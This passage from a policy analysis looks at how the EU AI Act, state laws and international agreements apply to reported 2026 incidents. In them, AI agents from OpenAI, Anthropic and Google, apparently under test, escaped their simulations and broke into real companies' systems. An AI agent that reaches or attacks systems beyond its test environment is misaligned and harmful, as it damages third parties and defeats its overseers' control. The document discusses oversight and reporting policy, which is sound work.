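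An investigation that opens about six months after an intrusion is too late to stop it, but it could establish facts that outsiders have not yet been able to get, such as why OpenAI's staff let the suspicious run continue on 27 June and who was responsible for reading Anthropic's network logs. The Commission could demand both answers if the incidents fall within its authority.

### Is testing exempt as research?

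Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. Constantin cites lawyers who say the Act therefore does not cover the incidents, since the agents escaped during tests.

Bloomberg's sources described the opposing argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support, since it requires companies to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. But it can also mean that companies must deal with these risks only once the model is on sale.

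The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act contrasts with testing in a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI and Anthropic intended to run simulations, but their agents attacked real companies. A court might have to decide whether what the developer planned matters more than what actually happened. The exemption would also be harder to use for any model already on sale at the time of the test.

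Without an exemption, a university laboratory might have to answer to a regulator for every experiment, and a developer might avoid testing a model's dangerous abilities for fear of a fine. But developers often remove safeguards for these tests, and if the exemption covers them completely, the Commission will have the least authority over some of the riskiest work. Lawmakers could keep the exemption for the experiment and still require a report whenever an agent reaches someone else's system.

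### Sharing across borders

Like companies, national regulators each see only the information that reaches them. An agent can run in California, attack a company in New York and use a server in Germany within the same hour.

Government AI institutes have cooperated mainly on testing. Nine countries and the EU launched a network of institutes in November 2024. In its third joint exercise, in July 2025, institutes tested whether agents would leak sensitive information, assist with fraud or carry out cyberattacks, mostly to compare testing methods rather than rank models. Joint testing saves institutes from each designing the same test and helps show when a result depends on how a tester set up the agent. It makes oversight modestly easier, but it does not give an institute access to a model that a developer refuses to share, or warn anyone about an attack in progress.

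The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, includes shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call also promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta.

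Neither Google nor Meta has promised to send private alerts under the Paris Call, and those absences would have mattered in 2026. A private alert from OpenAI on 20 July would have started Anthropic's search at most three days earlier, because it began on 23 July. Google may have had a more useful warning, because news of Gemini's break-ins could have led other customers of Irregular straight to the fault in its tests.

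Public records cannot fill the gap. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tracks AI incidents through news articles. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* has an AI-written summary that describes three intrusions between April and July but omits the one in January. Such a tracker can show patterns in what companies have disclosed, but it cannot reveal incidents they have kept quiet. The OECD has also developed a common format for incident reports, and the European Commission (2025) wants its own monitoring to match that format where possible. A common format would help two governments recognise that they have reports of the same attack.

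On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A worldwide system could in principle include the United States and China, which the Paris Call does not. Chatham House, a British policy institute, doubts that governments can agree on one. It argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its own companies by treaty, that China cannot accept inspectors with access to confidential model weights, and that the UN's search for consensus tends to produce weak agreements. It expects strong international rules only after a crisis, if at all. The summer's incidents prompted new declarations within months, but no binding commitment among the leading AI powers.

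Countries could start with an agreement to share technical warnings, which would be a smaller step than a treaty on AI development. The agreement would not require anyone to inspect model weights or slow down research. Security teams already exchange information in a similar way, but governments would still have to trust one another not to exploit the weaknesses that the warnings describe.

### The case against relying on governments

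Regulators may be as short of reviewers as the companies they supervise. Chatham House argues that governments lack the computing power, expertise and legal authority to examine developers' models independently. The EU has now given the Commission much of the legal authority, but the Commission still needs people who can use it. When Britain founded its AI institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, or about £1 million a week. Few governments have matched that, and Chatham House says major private laboratories spend more than £100 million in a week.

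*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) adds that the AI Act assumes fairly stable products and clearly separate roles for the companies involved. Agents fit neither assumption well, because they choose new actions as they work and often depend on several companies' tools. The paper also warns that dividing enforcement between the AI Office and national authorities could delay action, and that occasional checks do not equip regulators to monitor agents or intervene. The July attack on Hugging Face supports the last point, because it took less time than the shortest deadline for reporting a cyberattack under the Code.

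More money would help with some of this. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its office, so the office need not depend entirely on state taxpayers. The office will still have to compete with those developers for experts.

National security concerns limit how widely officials can share what they learn. An incident report may describe a way around a model's safeguards or a weakness in a named company's systems, and a collection of such reports would be valuable to a spy. California requires officials to "strongly consider" these risks before they pass a report on. But a warning can often be useful without the dangerous details. For example, the warning "Check whether your tests at Irregular can reach the internet" would have been enough to prompt a search.

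Some critics worry more about government misuse than about leaks. A government that can inspect the most capable models and block their release learns what they can do, and might use them for surveillance or cyberattacks. The two state laws offer little protection against this because their definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Dividing authority among regulators, courts and independent evaluators would reduce the danger but slow the response to an incident.

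The most immediate obstacle is American politics, since most of the leading developers are in the United States. On 19 November, President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The Next Web reports that he has also threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google under a different law. The Commission may consider that threat when it decides whether to investigate two more American companies.

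Federal policy could also undo the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Both states would let a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of their own if it is at least as strict. Congress could therefore spare companies from filing separate reports and set up a national office to pass on warnings, or it could override the state laws without replacing them.
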